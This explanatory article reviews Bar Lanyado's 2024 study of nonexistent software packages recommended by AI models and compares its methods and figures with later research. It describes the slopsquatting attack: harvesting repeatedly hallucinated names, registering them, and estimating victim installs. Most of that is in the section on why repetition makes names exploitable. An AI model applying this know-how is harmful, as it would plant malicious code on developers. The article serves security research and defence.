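# Bar Lanyado's 2024 Lasso Security study of software packages invented by AI models

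## What did the study test, and how?

Bar Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* studies nonexistent software packages that AI models recommend. Lanyado, a security researcher, published it on 28 March 2024 on the blog of his employer, Lasso Security, which sells security products for large language models. He put tens of thousands of programming questions to four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Cohere's Coral. He reported invented packages in response to 22.2% to 64.5% of the questions, depending on the model, and some of the invented names came back when he asked again. An attacker can publish malicious code under such a name and wait for people to install it.

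### Packages, registries and invented names

Programmers seldom write every part of a program themselves. They rely on packages, which are bundles of reusable code that a developer installs by name with a single command. Most packages for a given language are kept in a public store called a package registry. Python's registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm, which also serves Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic academic study of invented packages, reported 573,000 packages on PyPI and 5.1 million on npm.

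To install a package, a developer types `pip install` for Python or `npm install` for Node.js, followed by the package's name. The command finds that name in the registry, then downloads and installs the package and any others it depends on. Nobody has to inspect the code first, and the installation can run any code the publisher chooses. Almost anyone can publish to the registries, and Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) note in *Package Hallucinations*, a plain-language account of their research, that people can upload packages anonymously and without rigorous oversight. Finding a name in the registry therefore tells a developer very little about whether the package is safe.

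A package hallucination is an AI model's recommendation of a package that does not exist. Language models generate text from patterns in their training data, so they can produce a name that resembles real package names but belongs to no package. The mistake does little harm while no package has that name, because the install command returns an error. But if someone notices the invented name and publishes a package under it, the same command works, and the next developer who follows the advice runs that person's code.

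Attackers already used similar tricks, such as typosquatting, in which they publish malicious packages under misspellings of popular names and wait for a developer to mistype. An attack that uses a hallucinated name doesn't need a typing error, because the developer copies the name the model invented.

### The 2023 study at Vulcan Cyber

Lanyado first described the attack in June 2023 in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, while he worked at another security company, Vulcan Cyber. He and two contributors looked for packages that ChatGPT recommended but nobody had published. They took their questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. They collected the first 100 questions on each of more than 40 subjects, such as parsing, web scraping and the database ArangoDB, and kept only those that asked how to do something.

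Lanyado tested GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time and had training data up to September 2021. He sent it the questions through its API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests, because an attacker would want to collect as many invented names as possible in the shortest time. After each answer, he asked for more packages that solve the same problem. He then extracted the package names from the install commands in the answers and checked whether each package existed. If one didn't, he tried to publish a package under that name, which was a useful check because an attacker can't use a name that the registry refuses.

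ChatGPT named at least one unpublished package in response to more than 40 of the 201 Node.js questions (about 20%) and more than 80 of the 227 Python questions (about 35%). The share of invented names among all the package names it gave could have been a good deal lower, but Lanyado did not report it. In total, he collected more than 50 unpublished names for npm and more than 100 for Python.

Lanyado also staged a complete attack. ChatGPT recommended an npm package called arangodb, which did not exist, and he published a package with harmless code under that name. A simulated victim then asked ChatGPT a similar question, got the same recommendation and installed the package, which sent the computer's name and a file path to the simulated attacker's server.

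The size of this first study is slightly uncertain. In the 2024 post, Lanyado described it as 457 questions in two languages, almost 30% of which produced a hallucinated package. The two counts from 2023 add up to 428, and he did not account for the other 29. When he described the question set in 2023, he also mentioned a third language, Go, but he reported no Go results and referred to two languages in both posts. The difference hardly matters to the finding, because 120 questions with an invented package would be 28% of 428 or 26% of 457.

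### The 2024 study

Lanyado's study at Lasso Security had five aims. He wanted to find out whether models still invented packages six months after his first study or whether their makers had dealt with the problem. He also wanted to see whether his earlier percentages would hold for a larger set of questions and for other models, and whether more than one model would invent the same name, which is called a cross-model hallucination. The fourth aim was to measure repetition. When the first study came out, SC Media, a trade publication, quoted him as calling it "very concerning how repetitive" ChatGPT's answers were, but he had published no figure for this. Finally, he wanted to test the attack in the real world, on developers who knew nothing about the research.

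The "six months" must refer to when Lanyado did the research, because the second post appeared nearly ten months after the first. By then, an empty package he had uploaded under one of the invented names, huggingface-cli, had been downloaded over three months, so he had evidently begun his tests by the end of 2023.

By his count, Lanyado first gathered questions on over 100 subjects in five programming languages (Python, Node.js, Go, .NET and Ruby). As before, he kept only the "how to" questions, because they resemble what developers ask in their daily work and can lead the model to offer a package as the solution. He reported a final total of 47,803 questions, which he put to the four models through their APIs.

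Lanyado sent the requests through LangChain, an open-source framework for building software on top of language models. He kept LangChain's default prompt, an instruction sent with each question for the model to admit when it did not know the answer. He expected this to make hallucinations less likely. He did not describe asking the same questions without the instruction, so the study does not show whether it helped.

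It is also uncertain which prompt he meant, because LangChain has more than one that fits. LangChain's *DEFAULT_TEMPLATE*, the stock prompt for conversations, describes an AI that "truthfully says it does not know" when it lacks an answer. It also describes the AI as talkative and generous with specific details, which could well encourage a model to name packages. LangChain's *system_template* directly tells the model not to make up an answer, but it is meant for questions about supplied text, and Lanyado mentioned no such text. The conversational prompt seems more likely because it has a slot for the earlier part of a conversation, which a follow-up question would need.

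Lanyado asked follow-up questions in 2024 too, although the text of his post does not describe them. According to Dark Reading's *Pervasive LLM Hallucinations Expand Code Developer Attack Surface*, for which he gave comments, he asked each model a coding question and requested a package for it, then asked for 10 more packages for the same problem. This is a good way to collect invented names, as an attacker would, but it probably overstates how often a developer with a single question would encounter one. A developer with a working answer may never ask for 10 alternatives, and a model that has already named the obvious packages is left with obscure ones. Each additional name is also another chance for the question to count as one that produced a hallucination.

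Lanyado compared the lists of invented package names between models to find overlaps. He then tested whether a model would invent the same package every time it was asked the same question. He randomly picked 20 questions that had produced a hallucinated package the first time and asked each one 100 times on each model. If all four models received the same 20 questions, the test took 8,000 queries.

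The repetition rate, which Lanyado calls "repetitiveness", measures how often a hallucinated name returns when a question is asked again. It covers only questions that had already produced a hallucinated name, and the sample of 20 questions is small. Lanyado does not say whether a question qualified if any one of the four models had failed on it. If so, some models may have been asked questions for which they had not invented a package, which would make their rates look lower.

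### What Lanyado left unexplained

The study was published as a company blog post with no methods section, and it leaves out much that another researcher would need to repeat the work. Most obviously, its two figures for the number of questions conflict. Lanyado wrote that he had collected 2,500 questions and kept only the "how to" ones, but two sentences later he put the total of "how to" questions at 47,803, when filtering should have left fewer than he started with. In 2023, his selection had cut about 4,000 questions to a few hundred.

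Journalists resolved the contradiction in different ways. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* gives the number of questions as 2,500, SecurityWeek's *AI Hallucinated Packages Fool Unsuspecting Developers* as over 40,000, and *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, as roughly 47,000. Lanyado mentioned almost 48,000 questions to Dark Reading, so he very probably asked the larger number. The 2,500 may have been a starting set that he later expanded, or a mistake. He did not say where the questions came from this time, so it is unclear whether he used Stack Overflow again.

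The post also does not give the models' settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Spracklen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of the package names it gave at the maximum temperature, compared with under 6% in their main test. The rate for OpenAI's models rose only slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1, the range that covers most default settings. Temperature is therefore unlikely to have had much effect on Lanyado's figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 unless he chose an unusual value. The exact versions of the models are also unknown, and the name of one is uncertain, since Lanyado called the Cohere model Coral and ITPro called it Command.

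The most serious omission in Lanyado's post is how he extracted the package names and checked them. Spracklen and colleagues explain that the code a model writes usually refers to modules, the smaller units inside a package, and that a module's name can differ from its package's. For instance, a Python program that contains the line `import yaml` needs the package PyYAML. Someone who collects names from such lines will count some real packages as inventions. Install commands are safer because they contain the package name itself, but only 7% of outputs in the tests by Spracklen and colleagues included one. In 2023, Lanyado got around this, at least in his demonstration, by telling ChatGPT to answer with an install command. He may have done the same in 2024, but the post does not confirm it.

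Checking whether a package exists is error-prone because registries change daily, so a saved list of their contents soon goes out of date. Later researchers with more elaborate methods have made mistakes at this step. In its first three versions, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of five newer models, compared names with package lists from 2025 and treated the module names of real packages as package names. Either mistake can make a real package look like a hallucination. Lanyado noted that Go has no central registry and that its packages sit at scattered web addresses. He must have checked Go names differently from Python names, but he did not describe how, or say when he checked any of the names.

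Access to the raw answers would settle most of these questions. Lanyado's post does not link to any data, question list or code, and it is unclear whether Lasso Security released any elsewhere. Spracklen and colleagues, who call his work "preliminary tests", published their prompts, generated code samples and software. They also gave the date of the registry lists they checked each name against, 10 January 2024.

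## How often did each model invent a package, and do the figures hold up?

GPT-3.5 invented a package in response to 22.2% of the questions, GPT-4 to 24.2%, Coral to 29.1% and Gemini Pro to 64.5%. Lanyado told Dark Reading that the average was 35%, which is the unweighted mean of the four figures. Without Gemini Pro, the mean is about 25%.

Surprisingly, GPT-4, the more advanced of the two OpenAI models, invented packages slightly more often than GPT-3.5. The gap of two percentage points could easily be chance if Lanyado asked 2,500 questions, but not if he asked 47,803. His rate for GPT-3.5 was lower than the almost 30% he reported from 2023, but he had also changed the questions, the languages and the prompt, so the drop does not show that OpenAI had reduced the problem.

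GPT-4's rate of inventing packages varied moderately between programming languages. According to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, it invented a package for 30.9% of questions about Go, 28.7% for .NET, 25% for Python, 23.5% for Ruby and 19.3% for Node.js.

### A larger study with much lower rates

Spracklen and colleagues, in a 2025 USENIX Security paper, reported far lower rates for the same OpenAI models. They tested 16 models on Python and 14 of them on JavaScript. About half of their prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of widely used packages, so that the prompts would cover the full range of tasks for which packages exist. Each model wrote 19,200 code samples per language, for a total of 576,000.

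The researchers then had to work out which packages each piece of code needed. They collected the names in any install commands, asked the model which packages its code required, and separately asked it which packages would help with the original task.

The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were hallucinated. The open-source models averaged 21.7% and OpenAI's models averaged 5.2%. GPT-3.5's rate was 5.76% for Python and 8.65% for JavaScript, while GPT-4's was 4.05% for Python and 5.29% for JavaScript.

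Spracklen and colleagues described Lanyado's figures as 4 to 6 times higher than their own for Python. They swapped his two results, giving 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. The mistake makes little difference, because with the correct figures his rate is 3.9 times theirs for GPT-3.5 and 6 times theirs for GPT-4. The bigger problem is that the two studies almost certainly measured different things.

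### Share of questions or share of packages

Spracklen and colleagues reported the share of all the package names a model gave that were hallucinated. Lanyado's figures are very probably the share of questions whose answers contained at least one hallucinated package. He never defined them, and wrote only that he received, for example, "24.2% of hallucinations". But in the same post he gave his 2023 result as a share of questions, and Dark Reading presented the new figures as shares of "conversations".

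When a model names several packages per question, the per-question rate can be much higher than the per-package rate, because a question counts if even one name is invented. If each name has a probability *p* of being invented, the probability that at least one of the *n* names in a conversation is invented is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With the 4.05% that Spracklen and colleagues found for GPT-4 and seven names per conversation, this is 1 − 0.9595^7, or about 25%. Lanyado's figure for GPT-4 was 24.2%.

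Seven names per question is only an illustration, since Lanyado did not say how many he collected. He requested one package and then 10 more, and with 11 names the formula gives about 37%. The formula also assumes that the names are independent of each other, which is unlikely. A model that has no suitable package to recommend may well invent several in a row, and the same number of invented names would then affect fewer questions.

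Even without assuming independence, the share of questions with an invented name can't be larger than the average number of invented names per question, which is the per-package rate multiplied by the average number of names. So if the per-package rates of Spracklen and colleagues also applied to Lanyado's questions, GPT-4 must have given him an average of at least six names per question, and GPT-3.5 at least about four. Both numbers are plausible because he asked for 11.

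In the Python tests by Spracklen and colleagues, GPT-4 gave 73,396 package names for 19,200 pieces of code, or 3.8 each, and 2,969 of the names were hallucinated. Even if each hallucinated name came from a different piece of code, only 15.5% of the pieces would be affected. Lanyado's rate for GPT-4 in Python was 25%, so his per-question rate is at least 1.6 times theirs. That gap may be much smaller than sixfold, and it could exist because GPT-4 listed more names per question in his tests.

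The two studies are therefore compatible, although Lanyado's percentages are higher. Even for Gemini Pro, a per-package rate of about 9% would produce his 64.5% if each conversation contained 11 independent names.

### Other reasons why the rates differ

The wording of the questions has a large effect. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) also measured per-question rates, and found only 3.52% for Python and 1.76% for JavaScript with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4. They combined 13 programming tasks with seven ways of asking, only one of which asked for as many as five libraries (packages). They also collected names only from code, so they would have missed a package that the model named only in a list. GPT-4o may have been better than GPT-4, but it also had far fewer chances to invent a package.

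Some prompts are more likely than others to make a model invent a package. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 300 Python prompts that ranged from routine coding to deliberate baits. The study's software checked each answer and let the model try again if it found a suspect package. The second attempt also failed for 0% to 10% of routine prompts and 40% to 73% of baits. These failures include more than hallucinations, because about half of the flagged packages existed and only looked suspicious. Lanyado's "how to" questions invited the models to suggest a package but were not baits.

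Longer lists may contain a larger share of invented packages, since a model is likely to name the best-known packages first. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found some evidence of this when they asked eight small models for lists of packages. In most of their tests, the prompts that produced longer lists also produced a larger share of invented names, although part of the difference comes from how they counted answers with no packages.

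Lanyado's extra languages explain little of the gap, at least for GPT-4. GPT-4's rates for Python and Node.js alone average about 22%, compared with 24.2% for all five languages. Other researchers have found larger differences between languages. In tests by Krishna and colleagues, GPT-4o's rate rose to 10.99% for Rust, which has a much smaller registry than Python or JavaScript. For the small models that Djire and colleagues tested, the per-package rate averaged 38.2% for Ruby and 24.7% for Python. In *Secure or Suspect* (2025), a study of the commands models write to install Go packages, the models invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave.

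Errors in checking the names could matter more. Python's standard library modules need no installation and are not listed in the PyPI registry, so a researcher who looks for them there will wrongly count them as inventions. In tests by Djire and colleagues, this mistake raised the measured rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

Raj and Sahu had an even bigger problem. The first version of their software mistook ordinary words and abbreviations in the answers for package names, and it flagged packages for 79% of prompts. Fixing this lowered the figure to 57%, and also matching module names to the packages that contain them lowered it to 30%. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because the three versions ran on overlapping but not identical prompts, but most of the original flags were probably false.

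Since Lanyado did not explain his checks, his figures may contain similar errors. If a fifth of the questions he counted were false alarms, GPT-4's rate would fall from 24.2% to about 19%.

### Rates for newer models

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, by the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov, is the most direct update. In April 2026, he ran the prompts published by Spracklen and colleagues on five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, released in November 2026, replaces all his earlier figures. For that version, he checked the package names against the live registries and counted a name as hallucinated only if no package had that name when the model answered.

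| Model | Per-package rate | Per-question rate | Prompts with a refusal or no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

Churilov's per-question rates are lower than the per-package rates because many answers contained no package. The counts imply that the models named about 0.5 to 0.9 packages per answer on average. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest per-package rate and the lowest per-question rate, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.39% is not directly comparable with the 64.5% that Lanyado reported for Gemini Pro, because Lanyado kept asking for more packages and Churilov did not.

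The per-package rates are close to those of OpenAI's models in the tests by Spracklen and colleagues, where the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59% for Python. This suggests that the leading models had improved little by this measure in about two years. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had improved more. One of them, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, far below the 21.7% average for the open-source models in the earlier study.

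The comparison is only approximate. Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list the packages. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look better. All five of Churilov's models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, while most of the models in the earlier study did worse in JavaScript.

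Churilov's corrections lowered the hallucination rates of all five models by about a fifth, which shows how much the checking method matters even with recent models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, he removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions he had originally counted as hallucinated packages. Of the 296, 189 were correct names of modules in real packages.

Ordinary programming tasks may produce far fewer inventions than these prompts. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, 189 Python tasks that mostly called for well-known packages. After they matched module names to packages, the hallucination rate was close to zero. They had to add 100 prompts about obscure or invented libraries to get enough hallucinations to test their detection software.

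Small models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. Djire and colleagues checked names against registry lists from March 2026 and found per-package rates from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In each of the three model families they tested in two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate.

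### Agents that can look packages up

Lanyado and Churilov tested models that answered from memory. Many developers now use coding agents, AI systems that can search the web, run commands and correct their own code. An agent could look for a package in the registry before recommending it, and Churilov notes that such a check could eliminate hallucinations.

The available evidence suggests that coding agents reduce the problem but do not solve it. *Slopsquatting*, Park's 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, compared 11 models with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Park first gave the models 100 web development tasks that called for very new packages, then ran the 10 tasks with the most hallucinations through the agents by hand. Claude Code and Codex roughly halved the number of invented names. Cursor, which he had connected to web search and current software documentation,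 invented the fewest.

Park's test probably gives a poor estimate of how much agents help. He selected the tasks on which the models had done worst, so some improvement on a second run would be likely even without better tools. Some of the tasks also required libraries that did not exist. One task named five libraries, and Codex listed five packages, four of which were missing from PyPI. Codex should have noticed the problem, but it did not invent the names. Park's method also counted at least one module of a real package, opentelemetry, as a hallucination.

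Giving a model registry information does not always help either. Djire and colleagues tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database, here the package registry, and adds relevant entries to the prompt. The average per-package rate across their small models fell by 10.7 percentage points for Python and by more than 20 for Ruby and Rust. For JavaScript, it rose by 12.7 points, and seven of the eight models did worse than without retrieval. The researchers suspect that the way they set up the npm search caused the problem.

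## How often did the same invented name come back?

Lanyado reported repetition rates of 13.6% for GPT-3.5, 14% for Gemini Pro, 19.6% for GPT-4 and 24.2% for Coral. The average is about 18%, the figure he gave Dark Reading. Gemini Pro invented packages most often, for almost two thirds of the questions, but had the second-lowest repetition rate.

### What the rates might mean

Lanyado never defined the repetition rate and wrote only that GPT-4, for example, had "19.6% of repetitiveness". It most naturally means the share of repeat answers that contained the original invented name. Coral would then have given the same name in about 24 of every 100 repeat answers. The Dark Reading reporter understood it this way and wrote that Coral produced the same hallucinated packages "over 24% of the time".

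The rates could also be the share of invented names that ever came back, which can be very different from the share of answers containing a repeated name. Suppose a model answers one question 100 times, giving the same invented name in 20 answers and a new one in each of the other 80. The repeated name appears in 20% of the answers, but only one of the 81 invented names, or about 1%, ever came back. If a model instead invents only five different names in 100 answers, and one appears twice and the others once, 20% of the names came back, even though no name appeared in more than 2% of the answers.

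The four rates are more likely to be shares of answers than shares of invented names, and shares of answers are also easier to compare with later research. If Lanyado had followed one invented name for each of the 20 questions and counted how many returned, every rate would be a multiple of 5%, and none is. The rates could still be based on names if he followed more than 20, which is possible because he asked for up to 11 packages per question.

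### Differences between the models

Coral's rate is almost twice that of GPT-3.5, but 20 questions are too few to show that Coral is more repetitive. Asking each question 100 times helps less than it seems, because a model's answers to the same question tend to be similar. In the extreme case, if a model always repeats its invented name for some questions and never does for the others, each question provides only one piece of information, however many times the researcher asks it.

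The standard error measures how far a result typically differs from the true value by chance. In this extreme case, with a true rate of 20%, it is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. The gap between Coral and GPT-3.5 is 10.6 points. Coral's rate would correspond to about five questions out of 20 and GPT-3.5's to about three, so the ranking would depend on a difference of about two questions.

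Asking every model the same 20 questions makes the comparison fairer, but one model can still look more repetitive by chance. If two equally repetitive models differ on only two questions, there is a 50% chance that the same model repeats itself more on both.

If each model's 2,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be only 0.9 points and the gap would be real. But they probably weren't independent, because a model's answer depends heavily on the question. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of hallucinations in code from 17 models, found that the prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model only 15%. The study measured whether models hallucinated, not whether they repeated a name, but it suggests that a different set of 20 questions could have changed all of Lanyado's rates.

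### A larger repetition test

Spracklen and colleagues randomly chose 500 Python prompts that had produced a hallucinated package, ran each one 10 more times and counted how often the same package name came back. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and two small open-source models, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B.

The invented name came back all 10 times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. It came back more than once for 58%, so about 15% of the prompts produced it between two and nine times, and about 3% produced it exactly once. For all four models, most prompts produced the name either every time or never.

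An average hides this split. The shares imply that the original name appeared in roughly 46% to 57% of repeat answers, yet very few prompts produced it about half the time. A rate of 20% in Lanyado's test could likewise mean that every question produced its original name again one time in five, or that four questions always did and the other 16 never did. The results from Spracklen and colleagues suggest that a split is more likely. A split would also make the ranking of the models Lanyado tested least reliable.

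If Lanyado's rates are shares of answers, his average of 18% is less than half of what Spracklen and colleagues found. The way he chose the 20 questions may explain the difference.

Temperature could also matter. In their main test, Spracklen and colleagues set it to 0.7 when a model wrote code and to 0.01 when it listed packages. At 0.01, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so a name it listed in direct response to the prompt would nearly always return. A name it listed for a particular piece of code could disappear when the model wrote different code the next time. If the researchers kept these settings for the repetition test, the settings may explain part of both extremes.

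Some models probably repeat invented names much more often than others, even if Lanyado's sample was too small to show it. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied invented names of "skills", which are small bundles of instructions that AI agents download to learn a task. They ran 500 prompts 10 times each on seven systems and counted how often each system's most frequent invented name for each prompt appeared. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this name appeared in 7.8 of the 10 runs on average, and in all 10 runs in 53% of cases. With the open-weight models, it appeared in only 1.5 to 2 runs on average, close to the minimum possible value of 1.

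Tracking the most frequent name gives higher repetition rates than tracking the original one, so these results are not directly comparable with those of the package studies. Churilov's 2026 study, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, does not show how often newer models repeat invented package names, because he collected only one answer per prompt from each model.

### Differently worded questions

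Lanyado repeated his questions word for word, but two developers with the same problem will rarely describe it in the same words. He told Dark Reading that the question "could be totally different but on a similar subject" and still produce the hallucination. He also said he had received repeated packages for many different questions. His post gives no figures for this, and the repetition test did not measure it.

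Churilov's data offer some support. About 935 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers contained at least one invented package, but the model invented only 605 different names, so at least 330 of those answers, more than a third, must have contained only names that also appeared in other answers. He used each prompt once per model, so the repetition came from separate prompts. But some prompts may have been near-duplicates, and he did not measure how similar their subjects were.

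### Names that several models invented

Lanyado found 215 invented package names that all four of his models produced. It is hard to judge whether that is a lot, because he did not say how many different names the models invented in total. Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 shared the most invented names, and Coral and GPT-4 shared the fewest.

A count of shared names tends to be higher for models that invent many names, because they have more chances to match another model. Jaccard similarity corrects for this by dividing the number of names two models share by the number of different names they produced between them. It runs from 0, when they share nothing, to 1, when their lists are identical.

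If two models invent 100 names each and share 20, they have produced 180 different names, so their similarity is 20/180, or 0.11. If one of them shares 40 names with a model that invents 1,000, the number of shared names is twice as high, but the similarity is only 40/1,060, or 0.04. A drawback of this measure is that lists of such different lengths can never score above 0.1.

Gemini Pro invented packages for far more questions than the other models, which probably helped put it in the pair with the most shared names. But the number of inventions doesn't explain the rest of Lanyado's ranking. Coral and GPT-4 both invented packages for more questions than GPT-3.5. If only that number mattered, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have shared the fewest names, and Gemini Pro and Coral the most. The share of questions is only a rough guide to how many different names a model invented, but some models may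 have been more alike than others in the names they tended to invent.

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that 81% of the different hallucinated names each came from a single model. This surprised them because some of the models belonged to the same family and had presumably learned from the same data. Their finding is compatible with Lanyado's, since 215 names could be a very small share of all the names his models invented.

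Churilov found that his five newer models invented 2,282 different names, 104 of which came from all five. The Jaccard similarity between two models averaged 0.219 and ranged from 0.173 to 0.342. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini were the most alike, with 344 shared names out of 1,005. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.176, even though they come from the same company.

The models used the shared names disproportionately often. Churilov's 104 names were less than 5% of the different names but made up 42% of the mentions of hallucinated packages (2,699 of 6,363). Yuan and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern with skills, where names that at least two systems invented were 7.2% of the different names and 15.3% of the invented recommendations. A figure such as the 81% from Spracklen and colleagues counts each name once, however often the models produce it, so it probably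 understates how often a developer encounters a name that other models also invent.

Counting real names as invented may inflate the number of shared names, because models tend to agree on real names. Churilov rechecked the 139 names that all five models seemed to have invented and removed 35. For 26 of those removed, the models had correctly imported a module whose name differed from its package's. Lanyado's 215 names may include similar mistakes.

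### Why models might invent the same names

Churilov suggests two causes. Models may learn the same wrong name from shared training text, such as tutorials and forum posts that refer to a package by its module name or an informal name. They may also extend naming conventions too far. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names such as @ember/service, which look like npm packages but come inside Ember's main package. Churilov did not test either explanation and could not tell which one made DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini so similar.

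Spracklen and colleagues tested two possible sources of invented names. They first checked for packages that had been deleted from PyPI, but only 133 of 76,489 hallucinated Python names (0.17%) matched one. They then checked packages for other languages and found that 8.7% of the names were real JavaScript packages. Models therefore sometimes give a real name for the wrong language, but this accounts for a small part of the problem.

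Different models are more likely to invent the same package name when they mistake a real module for a package. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, compared the packages (which Rust programmers call crates) that six models invented. The average Jaccard similarity, a measure of overlap between sets, was about 0.44 for names of real modules mistaken for packages, but only 0.16 for other invented names. This difference would be expected if the models were trained on text about the same modules and made the same mistake about them. The researchers suggest incomplete training data as a likely reason, but they did not test it.

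Models can also agree about things that were not in their training data. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), one model wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts it had made up, and another model tried to answer them. The 13 models chose the "correct" answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the first model wrote a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, the average rose to 86%, even though the second model was not shown the paragraph.

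The experiment by Zhou and colleagues did not involve packages, and choosing among four answers is much easier than producing the same name unprompted. But it does show that different models can make things up in similar ways, so two models could invent the same package name without having seen it. Researchers could test this by searching the models' training text for the names they share, but OpenAI, Google and Cohere have not published that text for the models Lanyado used.

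## Why does repetition make an invented name exploitable?

An attacker who publishes malicious code under an invented name can harm only people who later get the same name from a model. Since 2025, security researchers have called this attack slopsquatting, from "slop", a dismissive word for AI output, and "squatting".

The number of installs an attacker can expect is roughly

expected installs = *q* × *r* × *c*

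where *q* is the number of similar questions people ask after the attacker has registered the name, *r* is the chance that an answer contains the name, and *c* is the chance that someone who receives the name installs the package.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that people ask a model 5,000 similar questions a month, the invented name appears in 20% of the answers, and 5% of the people who see it install the package. The attacker can then expect 5,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 50 installs a month. If the name appears in only one answer in 1,000, the attacker can expect one install every four months.

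Lanyado's average repetition rate of about 18% is the closest measure of *r* in his study, but it covers only identically worded questions. He did not estimate *q* or *c*. Installation may be much more likely with coding agents, because some can install packages without human approval. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article for the security company Aikido, Durnas therefore recommends restricting agents' permission to do this.

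An attacker can pick names that are more likely than average to be repeated by asking the same questions several times and registering only the names that keep appearing. This should often work, since many of the invented names in the repetition test by Spracklen and colleagues appeared every time. Publishing a package is free, and collecting names is cheap. Churilov estimated in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that his almost 200,000 answers cost about $1,160.

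A single registered package can reach more people when several models invent the same name. If three other models received as many questions and gave the name as often as the one in the example, the attacker could expect 200 installs a month instead of 50, without needing to know which model any victim used. A shared name is also likely to stay useful to the attacker for longer, because other models may still give it after one company replaces its model.

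### Which names an attacker can register

Some invented names are useless to an attacker because an outsider cannot publish anything under them. Lanyado found many such names in Go and .NET. Many of the invented Go addresses were under GitHub accounts or web domains that belonged to someone else. .NET's central registry reserves some prefixes, such as Microsoft, AWSSDK and Google, and many of the invented .NET names began with one of these.

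Anyone can register most unused names on PyPI and npm, but both registries restrict some. On npm, only the organization that owns a prefix such as @ember/ can publish packages under it, and the registry rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones. PyPI prohibits certain names and treats some spelling variants as the same name.

These rules can block many of the names that models share. In April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket an early list of names that all five of his models had invented. Under PyPI's rules, outsiders could register only 41 of the more than 100 Python names, and Socket judged that they could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Outsiders may be able to register a larger share of other invented names, because about half of the shared names on his corrected list differ from a real package's name by a single character, and registries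 are more likely to block names like that.

### The huggingface-cli test

Lanyado tested the attack on real developers with huggingface-cli, a Python package that models recommended although nobody had published it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a command-line tool that started with the command huggingface-cli, but the tool came in a package called huggingface_hub. According to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, the correct way to install it was `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under the name huggingface-cli.

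New packages attract automatic downloads, for example from security scanners. To estimate how many downloads came from scanners, Lanyado uploaded a second dummy package as a control, named blabladsa123 so that nobody would look for it. He reported that huggingface-cli received more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives the figure as more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Lanyado did not publish the number of downloads for blabladsa123, so other researchers cannot check how he separated the authentic downloads from the rest.

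Scanners alone would probably produce far fewer downloads than either figure. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a previously unused name on npm normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day and none afterward. Lanyado's package averaged more than 300 a day by his count, or more than 150 by the lower count. PyPI may attract more automatic downloads than npm, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

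However, the number of downloads can exceed the number of people who downloaded the package, because many companies use servers that reinstall a project's packages every time someone changes the code. A few busy projects could account for thousands of downloads.

It is much less certain that AI models caused the downloads. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* notes that they could also have come from bad advice on message boards or from users' own mistakes. Someone who knows the command huggingface-cli could easily guess that the package has the same name. Official documentation can contain this kind of error too. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes finding a command in the instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, whose name nobody had registered on npm.

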